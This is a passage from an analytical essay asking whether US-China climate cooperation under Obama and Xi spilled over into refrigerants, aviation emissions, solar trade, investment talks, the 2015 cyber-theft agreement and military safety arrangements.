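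The Kigali Amendment sets different timetables for different groups of countries. The United States is in the main group of developed countries. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, placed China in the earlier group of developing countries and India in a later group with nine other countries in South and West Asia. The dates below come from the International Institute of Refrigeration's *The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2018).

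| | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years that set the HFC part of the baseline | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Freeze at the baseline | None | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10% in 2019 | 10% in 2029 | 10% in 2032 |
| Further cuts | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 |
| Final cut | 85% in 2036 | 80% in 2045 | 85% in 2047 |

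A country measures its cuts from a baseline, which is its average HFC consumption in the years shown plus an allowance for the older chemicals that HFCs were replacing. China's allowance is larger than America's (65 percent of its earlier baseline for those chemicals, against 15 percent), and its later reference years let its HFC use keep growing for several years after Kigali. India got even more time. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat says the later group got its dates because some of the alternatives worked less well in very hot places. Washington and Beijing could push for early dates, but they could not get all developing countries to accept the same ones.

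Kigali binds its members more tightly than Paris does, because countries cannot choose their own targets and must limit production as well as consumption. It has also lasted, and by July 2026, 173 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified it and almost all had met their first targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The phase-down should prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon-dioxide-equivalent emissions by 2050, close to the 90 billion the White House hoped for in 2013.

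The Sunnylands understanding probably brought the amendment forward, because China was the largest producer of HFCs and had not previously supported amending the protocol. That meets the "not so soon" part of the definition of spillover. An amendment might eventually have passed anyway. The proposal was four years old when Obama and Xi first discussed it, the protocol already had its own fund and experts and a record of phasing out similar chemicals, and substitutes existed for many uses of HFCs. Kigali is the best example of the partnership's wider effects, but it is also the example that depended least on trust carrying over from one field to another.

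### Aircraft emissions

In Hangzhou, the two governments also supported a plan to limit the climate effect of international flights and wrote that they "expect to be early participants". The plan came from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, whose members adopted it the following month as the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA).

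Under the scheme, airlines may increase their emissions but must offset growth above a baseline, now 85 percent of the 2019 level. They can burn cleaner fuel or fly more efficiently, but in practice most will have to buy carbon credits. Each credit represents a tonne of carbon dioxide that someone else has avoided emitting, for instance by protecting a forest. The pilot phase (2021–2023) and first phase (2024–2026) are voluntary. In the second phase, which starts in 2027, ICAO uses 2018 traffic data to decide who has to take part.

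At first China seemed to be keeping its word. The agency's website listed it as a participant in January 2018, but the list of 29 June left it out, The Japan Times (2018) reported. *China opts out of UN's aviation emissions pilot deal*, published by Greenpeace's Unearthed, reported that a Chinese delegate denied anything had changed. The delegate said that China had made compromises to help get the scheme adopted in 2016, but had never decided to join either voluntary phase and had asked for a correction. That may have been true procedurally, but it is hard to reconcile with what Xi's government wrote in September 2016, even allowing for the vagueness of "expect". EnviroNews Nigeria's *China has turned back on deal to curb emissions from international flights* reported that European governments planned to press China to stay.

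They did not succeed. ICAO's official list for 2025, *CORSIA States for Chapter 3 State Pairs* (2024), has 128 countries, including the United States but not China. The scheme began with 88 countries in 2021 and the document records 40 additions, so no country had left and China cannot have taken part in any year from 2021 to 2025. It almost certainly stayed out in 2026 as well, because S&P Global reported in July 2025, when ICAO was preparing the 2026 list, that China, India and Brazil had still not committed to joining.

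China's absence mattered more than most countries' absence because the scheme covers a route only if the countries at both ends take part. Flights between the United States and China were therefore not covered, even when American airlines flew them.

China's objections were largely those it had raised for years in the climate talks. At the agency's 2022 assembly, it entered a formal reservation on the entire CORSIA resolution, according to GreenAir News. In a commentary published during the 2025 assembly, David Ma wrote that China thought the agency's targets might burden developing countries unfairly. It wanted each country to have more say over its baseline and over which credits counted, and recognition for credits from its own projects. Obama and Xi had agreed on wording for Paris about the duties of rich and poor countries, but that wording did not settle the same argument in another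 UN body, whose aviation scheme did not let each country choose its own target as Paris had.

Aviation also involved different officials. Ma describes aviation policy as mainly the work of the Civil Aviation Administration of China. Xie's commission had a smaller role, for example in trials of cleaner fuel. A promise in a presidential climate document did not give aviation officials a reason to accept new costs for Chinese airlines.

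Trump's 2017 announcement that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement may have made it easier for China to drop its promise on aviation, but it does not explain why China stayed in the agreement and out of the aviation scheme. The United States did roughly the reverse. It has left Paris, and as of an April 2026 column in the Taipei Times (2026), Trump had neither endorsed nor publicly criticised the aviation scheme, though the columnist thought he might still withdraw from it. Each government seems to have judged the two agreements separately, by the burdens they would impose at home.

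China may now be about to join. In December 2026, 中财网's *中国民航2027年入CORSIA 推动SAF与碳信用双爆发* (2026), an item on a Chinese finance portal, reported that the aviation regulator would take part from 2027 to 2029, covering all routes between China and other participating countries. It also mentioned a requirement that airlines in China use offset products recognised by the government, which is close to what Beijing had asked for. Joining in 2027, more than ten years after the promise in Hangzhou, would not make China an early participant, because participation stops being voluntary that year for countries with a large share of air traffic. According to ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter* (2026), the threshold is half a percent of the world total in 2018, or a place among the countries that together make up the top 90 percent, and China easily passes it.

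### Solar panels

Trade in clean-energy goods is a harder test because the two countries competed in this market. By 2012 Chinese companies dominated solar panel manufacturing, and American manufacturers complained that their Chinese rivals were selling below cost with the help of state subsidies.

In October 2012 the US Commerce Department set anti-dumping duties of 18.32 to 249.96 percent on Chinese solar cells and the panels made from them, and anti-subsidy duties of 14.78 to 15.97 percent. The highest anti-dumping rate applied to companies that had not shown they were independent of the Chinese state, and the large exporters paid much less. The duties applied only if the cells came from China, so Chinese panel makers started buying cells in Taiwan. SolarWorld, a German-owned manufacturer with a factory in Oregon, filed a second complaint at the end of 2013 to close this gap. On 16 December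 2014, less than five weeks after the Joint Announcement, the department ruled in its favour. The new anti-dumping duties on Chinese panels ranged from 26.71 to 165.04 percent and the anti-subsidy duties from 27.64 to 49.79 percent.

China had meanwhile targeted polysilicon, the purified silicon in most solar cells, which American companies exported to Chinese factories. Its Ministry of Commerce opened an investigation in July 2012, two months after the United States first imposed provisional anti-dumping duties on Chinese cells. In January 2014 the ministry set final anti-dumping duties of 53.3 to 57 percent on American producers, and anti-subsidy duties of up to 2.1 percent.

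The timing of the December 2014 ruling is weaker evidence than it seems, because American trade cases run on a timetable fixed by law. A company files a complaint, the Commerce Department calculates the duties, and a separate commission decides whether imports have harmed the domestic industry. The White House has little power to stop a case when relations improve. The second complaint was filed more than ten months before Obama and Xi made their announcement.

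More telling, the two governments never settled the dispute. US law allows the Commerce Department to suspend a case if the exporters or their government accept limits on prices or quantities. The European Union made such a deal with Chinese solar companies in 2013, without a climate partnership like the American one. Washington and Beijing had a strong climate reason to do the same, because the Joint Announcement committed China to a huge expansion of clean power and the United States to faster emission cuts, and duties on panels and polysilicon made both more expensive. Neither government held back to protect the climate work. The duties remained after Obama left office, and the later trade war and the 2024 tariffs added to them.

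The trade dispute did not damage the climate talks either. Stern phoned Xie about joint targets within weeks of the polysilicon ruling, and the two envoys worked towards Paris through the following year while the new panel duties took effect. The talks were insulated from the dispute, but the closeness of the two subjects made the dispute worse in one respect. Replacing coal in both countries would make the companies that supplied the alternatives valuable, and each government wanted those companies at home.

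### The investment treaty and two rival projects

The two governments had been negotiating a bilateral investment treaty since 2008. It would have protected each country's companies in the other and opened more of the Chinese economy to Americans. The main advance came in July 2013 at the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, to which the climate working group also reported. China agreed that the treaty would cover companies trying to enter its market as well as those already there, and that it would open every sector except those on a "negative list."

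This came a month after Sunnylands, but nothing suggests that the refrigerant deal contributed to it. China's new leaders were planning economic reforms and had their own reasons to want outside pressure. It also came 16 months before the Joint Announcement, so the climate targets cannot explain it.

After that the negotiators got stuck on the length of China's list. China offered its first list in June 2015, a shorter one in September, just before Xi's state visit, and another in 2016. The Americans still thought that too many sectors were closed, and the two sides also disagreed about the advantages of China's state-owned companies. Obama left office without a treaty, and the Trump administration let the talks lapse in 2017. The coming summit seems to have moved the talks along in 2015, as another had moved the climate talks along in 2014. But the deadline was not enough to produce a treaty,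 because China would have had to expose protected industries to foreign competition.

The method that had worked for climate, with separate national promises and no vote in Congress, was of little use for an investment treaty. Such a treaty has to bind both sides to the same rules, lets foreign companies take a government to arbitration, and needs the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate. Stern and Xie had no part in the treaty talks, and the goodwill between them could not have changed these requirements.

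The two governments were also building economic institutions that left each other out. Twelve countries, including the United States and Japan, signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership in February 2016. Obama openly defended it as a way to keep China from writing the rules of trade in Asia, but Trump withdrew the United States from it in January 2017. China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which lends for projects such as roads and power plants. Twenty-one countries signed its founding memorandum in Beijing on 24 October 2014, less than three weeks before the Joint Announcement. The United States urged its allies to stay out, but Britain joined in March 2015, and Germany, France and Italy followed. The failure of this campaign is enough to explain why the Obama administration softened its tone later that year.

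This rivalry does not prove that the climate partnership had no effect on economic relations, since both projects were under way before November 2014 and might have caused more friction without it. But the strong claim has very little support, even in areas closely related to climate policy. Cooperation spread to refrigerants, which Stern and Xie could negotiate themselves and for which a suitable treaty already existed. On aircraft emissions, it produced a sentence in a joint document, which China's aviation officials did not act on. In the solar and investment disputes, where an agreement would have hurt industries that each government wanted to protect, there is no sign that the climate work changed either side's position.

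## The 2015 agreement on commercial cyber theft

On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi promised that neither government would hack to steal business secrets to help its own companies. This promise is the best candidate for spillover from the climate partnership. The same two presidents had made the Joint Announcement ten months earlier, and the dispute over hacking was so bitter that China had broken off talks about it the year before.

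SolarWorld, the panel maker that filed the second American trade complaint, was one of the hacking victims. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, a Chinese army officer and at least one accomplice stole thousands of SolarWorld's files in 2012, at about the time the Commerce Department found that Chinese companies had dumped solar products. The files covered the company's costs, its production lines and its lawyers' advice on the trade case, all of which a Chinese competitor could have used.

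### The indictment and the suspended working group

The officer was one of five from Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army whom the Justice Department charged on 19 May 2014. The indictment had 31 counts and covered hacking between 2006 and 2014. Besides SolarWorld, the victims were Westinghouse, U.S. Steel, Alcoa, Allegheny Technologies and the steelworkers' union. The United States had never before brought criminal charges against agents of a foreign state for this kind of hacking. A trial was unlikely because the officers were in China.

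China replied the same day. In *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), its Ministry of Foreign Affairs denied that the government or army had ever stolen trade secrets, accused the United States of spying on Chinese companies and universities, and suspended the two countries' cyber working group. Three days later, Chen and Li (2014) reported in *China demands cyber charges be dropped* that China would not resume the talks unless Washington revoked the charges. Beijing also barred Windows 8 from new government computers. Glaser (2014), in *Still Treading Water, the Sixth S&ED*, counted this as retaliation, although the official reason was that Microsoft had stopped supporting an older version of Windows.

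The two governments disagreed about what the offence was. American officials distinguished between political and military espionage, which every country practises, and stealing from companies to help their competitors. In June 2014 the Chinese vice foreign minister Li Baodong rejected this distinction as a double standard, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Many Chinese officials could also answer American complaints by pointing to the scale of American surveillance, which Edward Snowden had revealed a year earlier.

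Kerry announced the cyber group and the climate group on the same visit to Beijing in April 2013, and both belonged to the Strategic and Economic Dialogue. When the Dialogue met in July 2014, seven weeks after the indictment, the Chinese side refused to restart the cyber group. Yang Jiechi, China's top diplomat, said it was up to Washington to create the right conditions. But the climate group announced eight joint projects on carbon capture and smart grids, and the two governments agreed to raise fuel-efficiency standards for cars and trucks. Klapper (2014) noted in *Kerry cites frank cyberhacking talks with China* that the only specifics announced were on climate.

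This is good evidence of insulation. China retaliated mainly in the field where it had been challenged and left the climate work alone, including the secret talks on joint targets. But the climate work didn't help to reopen the cyber talks, even though Kerry was responsible for both subjects. The Americans also didn't delay the indictment to protect the climate talks, which were three months old by then. That counts slightly against the anchor idea, though the prosecutors may not have known about the talks.

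### The threat of sanctions

The cyber group stayed suspended after the Joint Announcement, and the Beijing summit of November 2014 produced no cyber agreement. The United States increased its pressure on 1 April 2015, when Obama signed an executive order that allowed the government to freeze the property of people and companies involved in serious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets. Unlike an indictment, such sanctions could hurt a Chinese company without anyone appearing in an American court.

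Hackers then breached the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency. They took background-check records on 21.5 million people and, in a separate theft, personnel records on 4.2 million. Some people were in both sets, so the total was 22.1 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OPM Comes Clean*. American officials suspected China. On 23 September, when Xi was already in the United States, OPM (2015) announced that the hackers had also taken the fingerprints of about 5.6 million people, up from its first estimate of 1.1 million.

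The OPM breach made hacking a much bigger political issue, but the sanctions the administration was preparing targeted companies that had gained from commercial theft. CIO's *U.S. readies sanctions against China for cyber-spying* (2015) reported that the package left out the breach because officials considered it traditional intelligence work. Officials expected to name about five companies, according to Paletta and Davis's *White House Readying Sanctions Plan Against Chinese Firms for Cybertheft* (2015). Those companies might have lost access to American financial markets and trade, and their executives might have been unable to travel to the United States. The White House had not made a final decision, but the planning was far along and public by the end of August, less than four weeks before Xi's state visit.

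Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, to Washington with a delegation of police, security and internet officials. From 9 to 12 September, they met their American counterparts, including the homeland security secretary, Jeh Johnson, and the FBI director, James Comey. Fortune (2015), citing the Washington Post, reported that the two sides reached "substantial agreement" on several issues after an all-night session on the Friday, and that the administration put the sanctions on hold. The administration did not rule them out, and on 16 September, a week before Xi's visit, Obama still called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service.

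The people who negotiated the cyber agreement ran police forces and security services, and they held their talks outside the channels used by the climate envoys, Stern and Xie.

### What the two governments promised

The central promise is one sentence with three conditions. The White House and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it in the same words.

- The government itself must "conduct or knowingly support" the theft. A hacker acting alone would not put China in breach, and neither would an official whom the leadership could plausibly say it knew nothing about.
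- The hackers must take intellectual property, which includes trade secrets and other confidential business information.
- They must do so "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". If a government steals the design of an aircraft engine for its air force, it has kept the promise. If it passes the same design to a state-owned aircraft maker to help it win customers, it has broken it.

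Ordinary espionage therefore remained acceptable, including operations like the OPM breach. The promise also included no inspections or penalties. The two governments agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, set up a hotline, and hold ministerial talks twice a year to review how well they were answering those requests. Johnson and the US attorney general would lead the talks for the Americans, and the Chinese ministries of public security, state security and justice would take part. A separate group of experts would discuss rules for how states should behave online.

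Neither government had to admit anything. Both had always denied spying for commercial gain, so they could promise not to do it without contradicting themselves. China's concession was to accept the distinction that Li had rejected 15 months earlier.

Obama was cautious when he announced the deal. He said the question now was whether actions would follow words, and that he had told Xi he would use sanctions if necessary (The White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). Xi had told him that he couldn't guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this, but it showed how hard it would be to prove that the Chinese government had "knowingly" supported a theft.

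### Did China keep its promise?

The most detailed early evidence is *Redline Drawn* (2016), which the American security company FireEye published nine months after the agreement. It reviews the activity since early 2013 of 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It counts 262 compromises, defined as cases where a group entered a victim's network from outside. Of these, 182 affected American organisations, and the others were spread over 25 countries.

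The number of cyber intrusions FireEye documented fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Each monthly figure counts every intrusion active that month, so a long one appears in several months. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise.

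But FireEye also found that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. There was a further dip shortly before Xi's visit, which the analysts thought China might have arranged to avoid bad publicity. *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016) reports that American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye's conclusions. So neither the agreement nor the Joint Announcement, which came several months after the decline began, can have started it.

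FireEye's figures are more reliable for when the fall in intrusions began than for how large it was. The company could see only what happened on its customers' networks and in the breaches it investigated. The blog emptywheel complained that FireEye gave too little detail about where attacks had occurred, and that its examples included a good deal of what most countries would consider normal spying. It also pointed out that companies often call in investigators months or years after a break-in, so the count might rise later. This delay probably makes the figures for early 2016 too low, but it matters less for the downturn in mid-2014 because victims had had two years to discover those intrusions.

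FireEye had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the decline, since it sold protection against this threat. Later that summer it cut jobs and lowered its forecast of annual revenue from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, partly because breaches had become smaller and quicker to clean up, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*. A company with disappointing sales might welcome an outside explanation, but this is less of a worry because intelligence officials were saying similar things.

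The hacking continued, and between September 2015 and June 2016 FireEye saw 13 of the groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group collected data on navigation software at an American technology company, and another prepared to steal a European consultancy's files on technology used in US military projects. It is hard to say whether these cases broke the agreement, because navigation software has both military and commercial uses, and investigators who find an intruder in a network usually can't tell who will get the files. In June 2016 a senior US official told reporters that the government was not yet ready to declare China fully compliant, though a second round of the new ministerial talks had gone well (NDTV).

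American officials judged China's compliance more harshly under Trump, but not immediately. In October 2017 the two governments said they would keep carrying out the 2015 agreement. The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of February 2018 still put the volume of Chinese cyber activity well below its level before September 2015. The next month, however, the US Trade Representative concluded after an investigation that China was still breaking into American companies' networks for commercial gain. The Trump administration used the investigation to justify tariffs on Chinese goods, so it had a reason to find violations. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

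In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking for a group known as APT10, which it linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Prosecutors said that from about 2014 the group had broken into companies that manage other companies' computer systems and used that access to reach their clients. If they were right, the campaign began before Obama and Xi made their promise and continued afterwards. Clients have more trouble noticing attacks of this kind, so part of the decline that FireEye measured may reflect a move to better-hidden methods. The defendants charged in 2014 were soldiers, so the alleged link to the ministry suggests that some of the hacking had moved from the military to civilian intelligence.

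The evidence is too limited for a confident yes or no, because most of it comes from American sources and some of it concerns secret operations.

 

China probably did reduce commercial hacking for two or three years, beginning before it promised to, and later resumed at least some of it.

### Why the hacking fell, and why China made the promise

The fall in hacking began in mid-2014, and the promise came in September 2015, so they may have different causes.

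FireEye cited public exposure, American pressure, and Xi's military and political reforms as reasons for the decline. Exposure began in February 2013, when Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, published a detailed account of Unit 61398's thefts. The indictment followed in May 2014, and the decline started within months. The timing fits exposure and American pressure well, but it also fits Xi's efforts to bring Chinese hackers under central control. In February 2014 he took charge of a new party group on internet security, and his anti-corruption campaign was punishing officials and officers who used state resources for their own purposes. Soldiers who hacked companies for private clients would have been an obvious target. The major reorganisation of the army's cyber forces came only on 31 December 2015, too late to have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it.

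If Xi already wanted to curb freelance hacking, he gave up less by making the promise than it seemed. The threat of sanctions is enough to explain its timing. Xi's envoy was in Washington within two weeks of the first press reports about sanctions, and the administration shelved the sanctions once the talks had made progress. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, included the threat among the causes of the improvement. Xi also wanted his first state visit to the United States to go smoothly. Hackett (2016), who had been one of the sceptics, wrote in *Data Sheet* that they thought the agreement was mainly a way for Xi to save face.

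In November 2014, Obama and Xi held a summit and reached a climate deal, but no sanctions were imminent and they reached no cyber agreement. In September 2015, they again had a summit and a climate deal, but with sanctions imminent, they also reached a cyber agreement. This is only rough evidence that the threat of sanctions made the difference, since there were just two summits and trust might have needed the ten months between them to grow. But the cyber group remained suspended throughout those months, which would be surprising if trust had been growing.

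China also gave Britain much the same promise in October 2015, during Xi's visit to London, and the G20 countries endorsed the principle in November. Britain had no climate partnership with China on the American scale and had not threatened sanctions, so its case mostly suggests that China gave up little by repeating a promise it had already made to the United States.

No participant in the cyber talks seems to have credited climate cooperation for the agreement at the time, though a later memoir or interview might. At their news conference, Obama and Xi presented cyber and climate as separate results and attributed neither to the other. Stern and Xie did not mention the cyber agreement in their letters, written about three months later.

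Climate may have helped in a less direct way. The presidents planned to issue a joint climate statement during the visit, two months before the Paris conference, which gave both another reason not to let a quarrel over hacking spoil the visit. There is no direct evidence that this influenced either government. The Americans were willing to risk such a quarrel, since they prepared the sanctions and kept threatening to impose them until China negotiated.

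## Military safety agreements and the South China Sea

The summits of November 2014 and September 2015 also produced agreements between the American and Chinese armed forces to prevent collisions between their ships and aircraft. Over the same period, China built seven artificial islands in the South China Sea, and the US Navy sailed close to some of them to challenge Chinese claims. Military relations are a demanding but fair test of the strong claim, because mistrust was a major obstacle to military cooperation.

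### Close calls before the agreements

The two militaries had been talking about accidents since 1998, when they signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It set up meetings but contained no rules for encounters or procedure for a crisis. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, the Americans made an emergency landing on the island, and China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, neither China's Foreign Ministry nor its army would answer the American ambassador's calls immediately afterwards. The two defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008, but the US defence secretary did not use it a year later, when Chinese ships harassed American surveillance ships.

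Much of the danger came from a legal disagreement. A coastal state controls fishing and minerals in an exclusive economic zone that reaches up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. China holds that foreign forces need its consent to gather intelligence there, but the United States disagrees. American surveillance flights therefore continued, and Chinese pilots kept intercepting them. On 19 August 2014 a Chinese fighter brought its wingtips within 20 feet of an American P-8 patrol plane and then rolled over the top of it. The Japan Times reported soon afterwards that many analysts in both countries feared a "tipping point", beyond which each government would start preparing for a conflict it thought unavoidable. By then, Stern and Xie were six months into their secret talks on emission targets.

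### What the two governments agreed

The first memorandum, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014), provides for less than its title suggests. The two ministries may brief each other on policy papers, strategies and speeches, and invite each other to watch exercises, with at least eight weeks' notice. Colonels meet once a year to review progress. All of this is voluntary, and either side can withdraw in writing.

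Neither side has to announce a deployment or a missile launch. The United States wanted notice of launches, and some Chinese officers said privately that they wanted notice of American arms sales to Taiwan. Each government refused the other's request, according to the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project that tracks the region's maritime disputes.

The second memorandum, on encounters at sea and in the air, contained detailed rules only for ships, drawn from agreements both countries had already accepted. These included the international collision regulations and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a set of signals and safe distances that China's navy blocked in 2012 and approved in April 2014. The memorandum set no penalties and let each government keep its view of surveillance in the economic zone. Lincoln Daily News reported that the Chinese complained about American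 spy flights during the talks, and the Americans told them the flights would continue.

*Obama-Xi summit produces landmark deal to reduce dangerous military encounters* (Glaser, 2015) describes the rules for aircraft, which followed in September 2015. Pilots should identify themselves, say how they intend to manoeuvre, speak English on the radio and avoid rude language and gestures. They should not approach at an uncontrolled speed or point lasers that could hurt someone. The intercepting pilot is responsible for keeping a safe distance, and the other pilot should avoid reckless manoeuvres.

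The rules don't define a safe distance, so a Chinese fighter pilot, perhaps an inexperienced one, has to judge it in a split second. Several apply only "if mission permits", and none covers emergency landings, which caused much of the trouble in 2001. A second addition that month set out how the two ministries should notify each other of a military crisis. China Daily's *China, US seal deals on defense* (2015) presented both as trust-building measures.

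### Which talks came first

When Xi met Obama at Sunnylands in June 2013, he proposed working groups on both subjects. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) credits their discussion in its opening lines. The defence ministers accepted the proposal that August. Obama and Xi endorsed both ideas again in March 2014, when they met at a nuclear security summit in The Hague (RSIS, 2014). The working groups then met five times between July and November.

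Xi made his military proposal eight months before Stern first raised joint emission targets with Xie in February 2014, so the targets cannot have started the military talks. The climate working group was formed two months before the proposal, and the deal on refrigerants came out of the summit where Xi made the proposal. Climate and military cooperation began at almost the same time, when Xi was a new president and wanted to show that his "new type of great-power relations" meant something.

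Climate cooperation could still have sped up the military talks. The groups held their five rounds in about four months, after a year with little visible progress. But the P-8 incident and the summit deadline also explain this pace well. The incident "energized the U.S. government" before the Beijing summit, according to The National Interest's *MOUs*, and the negotiators seem to have run out of time for the air rules before the presidents met. Lawrence and colleagues warned that month that the quarrel over surveillance flights might derail the air rules. The two ministries finished them on 18 September 2015, a week before the presidents' next summit. An approaching summit probably sped up these talks in both years, as it had the climate talks.

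Officers and defence officials negotiated the memoranda, and no published account describes the climate negotiators, Stern and Xie, as taking part.

Like the Joint Announcement, the military agreements required little trust between the two governments, since both lose if their aircraft collide. Trust would have mattered more for issues the agreements left out, such as missile launches, on which the governments made no progress.

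Chinese officers may also not have thought about trust the way the American climate specialists did. A 1999 study cited by the Congressional Research Service found the two countries' approaches to military contact "diametrically opposed". The Americans started with junior-level contact and hoped to work up to strategic agreement, while the Chinese wanted strategic agreement before practical cooperation. In 2011 Chen Zhou, a researcher at China's Academy of Military Science, said that China's armed forces saw trust as a condition for openness, whereas Western forces used openness to build trust. The case for spillover from climate depends on the American view that practical cooperation builds trust. If Chen described his colleagues accurately, cooperation on smart grids would not have changed much for them while the United States was still selling arms to Taiwan.

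### Did the rules make encounters safer?

Outsiders can hardly tell whether the two militaries follow the memoranda, because the parties agreed to keep notifications and reviews confidential. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative suggested that if either government publicised another dangerous encounter, this would show that the measures were not working as intended.

By that test, the results were mixed. Glaser counted at least five unsafe intercepts in 2014 and fewer over the following year. The decline began before any rules for aircraft existed, so it may have come from orders within the Chinese military after the P-8 incident. On 15 September 2015, three days before the ministries finished signing the air rules, a Chinese fighter came within 500 feet of an American reconnaissance plane.

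On 17 May 2016, a week after the USS William P. Lawrence passed Fiery Cross Reef, two Chinese fighters flew within about 50 feet of an American EP-3 over the South China Sea, according to the Pentagon. China denied that its pilots had done anything unsafe and told the United States to stop the flights. On 7 June a Chinese fighter approached an American RC-135 too fast over the East China Sea. American commanders thought this was probably poor flying rather than a deliberate threat. Kerry was in Beijing that day for the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, where climate was again one of the more successful subjects. Both encounters show that climate contact at the highest level did not reliably affect how Chinese pilots behaved, though that would be a lot to expect of climate policy.

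### RIMPAC

The US Navy hosts the Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC), a large naval exercise, off Hawaii every two years. In June 2012 Chinese officers asked the visiting American commander why they had not been invited. The US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, announced an invitation that September, seven months before the climate working group was formed.

In 2014 China sent four ships, including a destroyer and a hospital ship, to RIMPAC, the US-led naval exercise near Hawaii, where they joined drills in gunnery, rescue, medicine and fighting piracy. China also asked for training in boarding a ship against resistance, with troops dropping from a helicopter. The Americans refused, partly because US law restricts what Chinese forces may learn from such contacts. China also sent a spy ship, which stayed outside Hawaii's territorial waters but inside the US exclusive economic zone. China objected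 when American ships did roughly the same thing near Hainan.

In 2016 China sent five ships and about 1,200 people to the US-led Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC) naval exercise, although some members of Congress wanted the Pentagon to exclude China because of its behaviour towards its neighbours. In May 2018, under the Trump administration, the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to that summer's exercise, citing Chinese anti-ship missiles, anti-aircraft missiles and jamming equipment on the Spratly Islands.

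The missiles are enough to explain why China lost its place, and they had not been there in 2016. The sequence also fits the anchor idea, because Trump had by then announced the US withdrawal from Paris and the climate partnership had ended. Hauger, Xue and Cao (2025) found in *Can Rivals Cooperate?* that the two armed forces had hardly worked together even on climate risks, partly because Chinese officers traditionally saw climate change as a development issue rather than a security one.

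### Islands and patrols

The Spratlys are a group of reefs and islets that China, Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia, Brunei and Taiwan claim in whole or in part. In late 2013 Chinese dredgers began pumping sand onto the reefs that China held. By late 2015 they had created more than 3,200 acres of land (about 13 square kilometres), by the Pentagon's count. Other claimants had also enlarged their outposts, but China accounted for about 95 percent of the new land. It built long runways on three of its seven new islands.

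China's dredging began after Sunnylands and the refrigerant deal, and continued through the secret talks on emission targets and the Joint Announcement. In August 2015, seven weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, Wang Yi said that China had stopped reclaiming land. It more likely stopped because the dredging was nearly finished than as a concession before the summit, since construction on the new land continued.

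At the news conference of 25 September 2015, where he and Obama presented their climate and cyber results, Xi said of the Spratlys that China "does not intend to pursue militarization". He did not define militarisation, and Chinese officials later argued that defensive equipment did not count. By the end of 2016, satellite pictures showed anti-aircraft guns on all seven islands that China held there. American officials treated Xi's statement as a promise, and the Pentagon accused him of breaking it when excluding China from the RIMPAC naval exercise. The American Foreign Policy Council complained that the promise "was only good for one year". There is no sign that Obama made any climate concession in exchange, and Xi had his own reason to make a reassuring remark that required little of him.

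A month later, on 27 October, the destroyer USS Lassen sailed within 12 nautical miles of Subi Reef, one of the new islands. China summoned the American ambassador and sent ships to follow the destroyer. Two days later the heads of the two navies spoke by video and agreed to keep using the code for encounters at sea. The weak claim predicts that an existing channel will calm a dispute, as happened here, but this channel belonged to the navies, not the climate partnership. The Paris conference opened 34 days after the patrol, and neither government appears to have threatened to cooperate less there.

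China had retaliated in other disputes, but usually in the field where it felt wronged. It suspended military contacts over arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010, much as it later suspended the cyber group. In the maritime dispute it mostly answered patrols with ships, aircraft and protests.

The last incident under Obama came on 15 December 2016, when a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines, as its survey ship was trying to recover it. The Americans radioed to demand it back, but the Chinese ignored them. China returned the drone five days later, after talks between the two militaries. By then the Paris Agreement was in force and Trump was about to take office, so the two governments had little climate cooperation left to protect.

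### The seven weeks before Hangzhou

The summer of 2016 is a good period for examining whether the two issues affected each other. On 12 July, an international tribunal in The Hague ruled on a case that the Philippines had brought against China in January 2013. On 3 September, Obama and Xi joined the Paris Agreement together in Hangzhou. Each government therefore wanted something from the other on climate during a serious maritime dispute.

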